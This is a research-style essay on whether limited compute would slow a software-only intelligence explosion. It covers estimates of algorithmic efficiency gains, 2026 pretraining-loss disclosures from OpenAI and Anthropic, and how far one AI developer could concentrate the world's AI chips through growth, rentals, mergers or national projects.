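Davidson thinks economy-wide estimates exaggerate the compute bottleneck. In many of those studies, the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two, so using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. Long-run studies also find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually find ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Factories may need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

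The economic studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Smarter researchers could drop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones, or pursue improvements that need little compute, such as better software around a finished model. If even one of these routes goes far enough, the bottleneck argument fails.

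Davidson considers ceilings below 10 implausible and doubts those below 30. This intuition is his main reason for thinking that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, but it concerns the very point in dispute. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. They said they were very uncertain and expected the time that experiments take to remain a constraint. Ho and Whitfill stress this too. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

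*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of Davidson's argument by giving human experts and AI models the same eight AI research problems and the same compute, 40 hours on a single H100. The humans and models only planned experiments and interpreted results, while another AI system wrote and ran all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

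Better judgment of this kind works like extra compute, so doubling it would also double the ceiling in the formula. Davidson's point about smarter researchers is therefore well supported, at least for small problems.

It is less clear how far this applies to frontier research, because each problem in TasteVal ran on one chip and came with a quick, reliable way to score a solution. Researchers at the frontier often lack such a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although the test was too small to rule out chance. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no essential component that was new to the literature, and the human experts' solutions had none either.

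More thinking by the same model had an uncertain effect. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It used compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports that extra reasoning helped agents train models for easier tests. On a hard mathematics test, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

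Agents can also save compute by wasting less of it. In tests on simulated chips, *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that agents spent only 52 percent of their chip time on work that their answers needed. Another 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the rest. Better management software removed over 80 percent of the extra time the agents took to reach an answer. A lab can make this large saving only once, and removing all the waste would not quite double the useful work.

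### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress therefore increases both labor and experiments, which raises the limit on research progress.

Skeptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the leading models. More efficient algorithms do not allow more of these experiments if the developer also uses the efficiency to make its leading models more capable. But commenters on Whitfill and Wu's work pointed out that the developer could keep its leading model at the same level of ability for a while and train it with less and less compute. Large experiments would then need less compute too, and an explosion would be possible even with a low elasticity.

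Davidson also argues from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier. Algorithms kept improving anyway. A commenter objected that individual labs may have run as many of these experiments as before because their budgets grew. A lab that raised its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model could still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run.

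Another commenter argued that history contradicts the formula itself. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labor has grown by three or four. Yet labs still want more chips and spend heavily on them. If compute and labor were strong complements, extra compute should be almost useless by now, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low ρ when K means raw compute, but a much weaker one when K means the number of large experiments, which has probably not grown much.

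*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a lab with today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time to work. It argues that if this lab would make much less progress than real labs do, then a lab with more and faster researchers should make much more, because it would be odd if labor stopped helping at exactly the level labs have now. One possible objection is that the imagined lab could not use all its compute, whereas real researchers already complain of having too little. In that case, labor might matter a lot up to roughly today's level and much less beyond it.

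Direct evidence on how much compute useful experiments need is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers could have made half of them on no more than eight H100s. But that half may provide less than half the benefit, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson) reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test.

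In 2025, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He expected compute to become a serious constraint only late in an explosion, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first. The results soon diverge, and with a thousand times the labor, progress is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. A supplier that has cut off a project's chips would have about five weeks to respond to a year's worth of software progress in the first case and eleven days in the second.

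### An experiment that could settle it

An AI company could learn much about whether fixed computing power slows research by randomly assigning similar research teams different amounts of labor and compute. The teams would start from the same code and work to the same deadline. The company would then train a large model with each team's improvements to see which improvements still worked at that scale. If teams with much more labor but ordinary compute did nearly as well as teams with more of both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

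A trial would need very large differences in labor to distinguish between values of ρ. In Davidson's version of the formula, four times the labor makes progress 1.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and twice as fast at ρ = 0, a gap that ordinary differences between teams could easily hide. A hundred times the labor makes progress 3.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. No company could hire that many people for a trial, but it could use AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute for human teams. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

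As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published a randomized trial that varied research teams' compute. TasteVal is the closest substitute, but it gave everyone the same compute. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a testing environment where experimenters can change an AI researcher's compute budget and hold everything else constant. Testing the results at full scale would take about as much compute as training a leading model, and few organizations have that much.

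Comparing agents that used different amounts of compute is not enough to show that compute improves results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between compute use and score across 312 runs, even within the same agent and model. But an agent whose work is going well may keep working longer, so success could have caused the extra compute use.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation that does not require the elasticity. They rate models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent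 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

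## How much more existing chips could yield

Software research on a fixed stock of chips can continue only while there are improvements left to find. A developer that could make its chips a million times more productive might manage without its suppliers for years, but one that could make them only ten times more productive would soon need new chips. Nobody has measured the limit, so estimates rely on past gains and on comparisons with human learning.

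### How fast efficiency has grown

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. If last year's methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and this year's need 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. Gains from better training data count too, even if the algorithm stays the same.

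One way to estimate the yearly rate is to pick a level of performance and plot the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date. The plot often has only a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the scores, compute and release dates of many AI models, but then the answer depends on the equation researchers choose.

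Epoch AI compares the main estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covered pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) plotted the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The ranges below are 80 percent intervals in the last two rows and 95 percent intervals in the others.

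| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are this wide partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute and models soon get nearly perfect scores on any one benchmark. There is also very little public data on training after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has happened.

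MIRI's straightforward analysis gave efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Shah wanted to separate this catching up from progress by the most efficient developers. A project cut off from new chips needs progress beyond the most efficient developers, because it has to build models better than any that exist.

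Some gains help only with catching up. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation alone does not let a developer surpass the best model it can already make.

A comparison of two OpenAI models is closer to the case of a fixed stock of chips. GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year.

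Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP per model, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

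That is far below Epoch AI's best guess of 10. Patel and Han tested only pretraining with public methods, and their models were tiny by current standards. They also think the main achievement of model research was making large training runs possible, because bigger models kept running out of memory or becoming unstable. A project that could not make its runs bigger would gain less from that research.

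### Gains that depend on scale

Some innovations improve efficiency only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. The best-studied example is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, about the size of a leading run in 2024 by the measure they used, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

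Most of that 20,000 comes from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. On this account, developers kept getting more efficient for years largely because they kept buying chips, which made these two old ideas more valuable. A project with a fixed stock of chips could not count on efficiency improving at the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, so their forecasts are not evidence against one.

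The experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure extrapolates the trend across six more orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* relies heavily on the same research to argue that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have mattered little. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher model needed only about a tenth as much compute as two openly published model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Gopher was not distilled from a larger model. The reply also credits Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with a roughly twofold gain.

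If DeepMind could get a tenfold gain from details of its recipe, some large gains do not require larger runs, and those from better data may be among them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that automated researchers could improve data just by trying many mixtures and testing the resulting models.

The importance of scale dependence also varies with how companies measure their progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it calculates a gain of about 3.3 times. To find the gain on fixed compute, it would need to train a downscaled version of the 2026 model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would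 need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that version, the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods this way every few months, when runs have grown only a little, and concludes that the effect on the chance of a software intelligence explosion is small.

The correction may still be large enough to matter. In this example, it reduces the gain from 1.7 doublings to 1.3, about a quarter. The same proportional reduction would lower Forethought's median for r (the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles) from 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. However, Davidson chose his numbers only to illustrate the calculation, and the real correction could be smaller.

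A developer with a fixed stock of chips can also make its training runs larger by giving them a larger share of that stock. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of disclosures by two of the company's founders. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in three months, so about 32,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in that time. A developer with a million H100s (an invented figure) could do runs ten times that size with about a third of its chips. It would have fewer chips for experiments and customers, but it could get some of the gains that come from scale without buying more.

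Epoch AI thinks all this makes an explosion less likely than most earlier analyses implied, but still possible. It gives about a 15 percent chance that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year of AI research becoming automated, an estimate near the low end of Davidson's range for a similar event.

### How much headroom is left

Past rates do not show when progress will stop. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could become between 6 and 16 factors of ten more efficient after AI can do all AI research. The estimate has two parts:

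- **Catching up with human learning: about 4 factors of ten.** Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and that a human learns with about a ten-thousandth of that, or 10^24 FLOP.
- **Going beyond human learning: 2 to 12 factors of ten.** Forethought listed possible gains from better data and better learning algorithms. It describes this part as involving "a fair amount of guesswork".

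Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on the starting point. If AI that can automate research needs only 10^26 FLOP, software improvements have already closed two of the four factors of ten that separated it from human learning. The remaining gap could be larger, because the count of training compute may leave out compute used to make the training data.

The gap between the brain and AI training is bigger when measured by energy use, but a project without new chips could not close all of it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, would take nearly 50,000 megawatt-hours, or about 10,000 times as much. If human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, the brain gets about 90 times as much computation from each unit of energy as an H100, which leaves only a factor of about 100 that depends on software.

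People also learn from much less text. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. This suggests that much better learning methods exist, but a person also learns by seeing and acting, has a brain shaped by evolution, and learns about far fewer subjects than Llama 3 had to. A method that needs less text might also need more computation for each word.

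Greenblatt guesses that even a millionfold increase in effective compute, the low end of Forethought's range, might let a developer run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. At Epoch AI's rate of ten times a year, software progress would take 6 to 16 years to reach the limits in Forethought's range, and at three times a year it would take 13 to 34. Automated research could shorten this a great deal, but a project would probably not reach the limit in its first year without new chips, and slower research would be the more immediate problem.

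### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text before any later training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record uses log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every word or word fragment in the test, so better predictions give a lower loss.

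OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, with a plausible range of four to ten times. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would suggest a slowdown.

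GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. An unreleased model from November, which METR left out of the fit, reached 0.732.

OpenAI may have found much more efficient methods in 2026, but the same curve could also come from larger training runs, data better suited to the test, or a quirk of the measurement. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and quickly scaled up its runs using compute it already had.

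The scores fit this story fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3.

A rough calculation shows that scale alone could explain the drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss falls in proportion to the 0.05 power of training compute. If that rule held for OpenAI's code, the drop would take about 30 times as much compute. Quadrupling efficiency each year over the two and a half years between those models would have had the same effect, and that rate is well within the ranges above.

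The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Training on more code could also lower the loss on a test made of code without improving the model as much in other areas.

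Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). The table gives some of the figures, as reported by 机器之心. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
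| 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Although the two companies' losses are not directly comparable, the shapes of their loss curves are. Anthropic's loss fell from Claude 1's 0.313 in March 2023 by about 0.018 a year until February 2025, then by about 0.025 a year until the release of Fable 5.2. Among the unreleased models it fell by about 0.05 a year, but that rate covers only three months. Anthropic's progress in pretraining has therefore sped up by perhaps three times at most, and by much less if only released models count. A sevenfold jump at OpenAI alone looks more like recovery from a delay than a sudden change in what software research can do.

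A lot of progress also doesn't show up in pretraining loss. The two Sonnet models in the table had the same loss, but the later one scored more than ten points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on the index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. In 2026, the improvement in OpenAI's loss sped up more than the improvement in its capability scores.

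Kaplan claims that algorithmic progress has become the main source of better models. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. This is good evidence that a project without new chips would not need ever-larger runs. But he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A project could therefore cope with a limit on the size of one run much more easily than with a limit on its total compute.

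### Telling efficiency from added compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release dates. If GPT-6.2 Astra used about as much compute as GPT-4o, better software would account for nearly all of the improvement. If it used 30 times as much, software might account for very little. The plot would still mix in gains that depend on scale, so companies would also need to publish the results of downscaled models, as Davidson asks them to. They would have to give the models the same test, and should date each model by when its training finished, because they hold some models back for months.

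Developers use compute for experiments as well as training. More chips for experiments can lead to better methods, which then look like pure gains in efficiency. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would have greatly expanded its research compute over the same period, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. In his model, tripling research compute makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast even if the researchers do not improve. To rule out extra research compute as the source of an apparent efficiency gain, a company would have to disclose how much compute it used each year for experiments and for generating data.

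Anthropic has much of this information, but publishing it might not settle the matter. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

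## How much of the world's AI computing power one developer could hold

A developer that could manage without new chips for a while would still need a large stock to start with, and how long it stayed ahead would depend partly on its rivals' stocks. If it held most of the world's AI compute, rivals would struggle to catch up even after learning its methods. No developer is close to holding that much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half.

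### Owning, renting and controlling

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that rent many of them out. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use.

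An AI lab may get only some of the chips its parent company owns. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems. Google DeepMind therefore had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

A developer controls chips if it can decide what they are used for next. A developer that leases chips has this control only until the lease ends, and some arrangements bring in revenue without giving it control. For example, Anthropic earns revenue when a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, but it may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that how such arrangements are counted could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

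A developer can also redirect the compute it controls. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve customers. It could have nearly doubled its research compute by turning those customers away, but it would have lost revenue that helps pay the rent on that compute.

### How good the estimates are

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The usage estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last two columns divide them by these two running totals.

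| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
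| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate the number of chips, based on Nvidia's sales of each model and the power each kind of server draws. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million chips, very close to the main estimate.

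The Anthropic figure is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. The gap may be because Anthropic rented cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI had to guess what share of Google's compute DeepMind gets, and considered anything from a third to two thirds plausible.

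The world total is uncertain too. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the count covers only five chip designers. It also compares chips by their rated peak speed, which may not match their speed in use. These figures are good enough to show that no lab had a majority of the world's compute, but not whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more.

### How quickly a share could grow

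OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but its growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The chips sold each quarter now add about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, compared with about six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

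According to the same update, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than it paid for cloud compute in all of 2025. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because newer chips do more per dollar and rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

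Both companies pay for this growth partly from revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

If a lab's compute and the world's both grow at steady rates, the lab's share after t years is

share = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t

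Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together hold 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Each year their share rises by a third, so it doubles in about 2.4 years. The table applies the formula to some other cases, always with fourfold growth for the labs:

| Labs | Change in share | Time if the world grows 3-fold | Time if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
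| Two leading labs | 20% to 40% | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Two leading labs | 20% to 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| OpenAI alone | 11% to 50% | 5.3 years | 3.5 years |
| All five labs | 38% to 80% | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

A slowdown in world chip production thus speeds up concentration, provided the labs can keep growing at the same rate. But they would be competing for the same chips. If all five grew equally fast and took over the entire world supply, OpenAI would have only about 28 percent of it, the same as its present share of the five labs' total. To get a majority, one developer would have to grow much faster than the other leading labs and faster than the world's total computing power.

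Even in the faster case, OpenAI would need three and a half years to reach half of the world's compute. A software explosion like the one Eth and Davidson describe could finish in much less time. A developer that started one would probably be limited to roughly the share of compute it already had, unless it could take over other companies' chips.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula eventually gives impossible results. If labs held 80 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grew fourfold in another year while the world's grew threefold, the formula would give them 107 percent.

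The labs would run short of new chips before that. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and adds 200 more in a year, tripling its stock. Labs that start the year with 67 units and quadruple them need all 200 of the new units. If the world's stock grows only 2.6-fold, the labs need every new chip once they start a year with about 53 percent of the stock. With a larger starting share, they would also have to take over chips that others already use, many of which are covered by long-term contracts.

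A lab that holds nearly all the world's compute can expand its compute only as fast as the world adds chips. For its compute to keep quadrupling every year, the world's stock would have to quadruple too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year. Spending on new capacity would therefore have to grow about 2.7-fold every year (4 ÷ 1.49).

Epoch AI expects companies to invest perhaps $1 trillion in AI chips and data centers in 2027, almost 1 percent of what the world produces in a year. If that investment grew 2.7-fold annually, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $52 trillion in 2031, close to half of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy. Chip factories and power supplies might cap investment at a lower level.

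The companies that pay for most data centers were already financially stretched in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, but lenders would want to see profits before financing spending that nearly triples every year.

Progress could continue after the labs ran out of compute to take over. If spending stayed flat after a year of 2.6-fold growth, better chips would still expand the world's stock of compute about 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.7-fold in the year after, with growth slowing toward 1.5-fold a year. A dominant lab could keep improving its models, but it could no longer extend its lead by buying chips faster than everyone else.

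### What landlords can charge

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, and part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Colossus 1 contains about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the total Anthropic was using five months earlier.

Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX can therefore take back the chips if it wants them for its own models, which it trains at Colossus 2. Still, 90 days might be enough for a developer in the middle of a software explosion to double its efficiency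 two or three times.

Google, the largest owner of AI chips, also rents from SpaceX. Since October 2026 it has been due to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 processors, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 that multi-year rentals cost in August 2025. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, but the gap suggests that suppliers can charge high prices when compute is scarce. This somewhat supports Davidson's argument that suppliers could take a large part of a leading project's gains.

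Anthropic has also committed to years of payments. The investment firm InterCapital puts the disclosed commitments under three of Anthropic's agreements at about $145 billion, including the SpaceX contract and more than $100 billion for Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about three years of revenue.

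Commitments of this size give Anthropic a claim on capacity that its rivals might otherwise get. They also make it dependent on continued growth, because it must pay even if demand for its models falls short. Its cloud providers also have an interest in its success. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic. A provider that cut Anthropic off would lose one of its biggest customers, though it might quickly find another while compute remains scarce.

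Renting lets a developer expand far beyond what it could buy outright. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies took on to build capacity for Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on the largest portion of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected portion.

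Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. Their owners lease them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which provides the space to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to support the rent payments. At one of the sites, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading labs' growth. That is reasonable for now, but these deals depend heavily on Broadcom and Google, which might not guarantee the debts of a tenant they thought was about to make their companies unnecessary.

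### Mergers, government orders and national projects

A merger could concentrate compute faster than new purchases could. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18 percent of the 16 million in operation. Even a merger of all five leading labs would have combined only 38 percent. The merged company would also still depend on outside owners for any compute the labs rent. SpaceX has already bought xAI and the coding company Cursor, but competition authorities would probably scrutinize a merger of two leading labs much more closely.

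Google could concentrate compute without a merger. It had perhaps 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Giving all of them to DeepMind would have slightly more than doubled the lab's compute, but only to about a fifth of the world total. Google would also have had to break its contracts with cloud customers and shut down AI systems that support its advertising business.

A national project could hold a much larger share. The five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute are all American, so if the US government could pool their chips, one project would immediately have that 71 percent. The chips would be of several incompatible kinds and spread across many sites, which would make them hard to use for a single training run. This would matter less for running small experiments and AI systems that do research, and Anthropic already works with chips from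 Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

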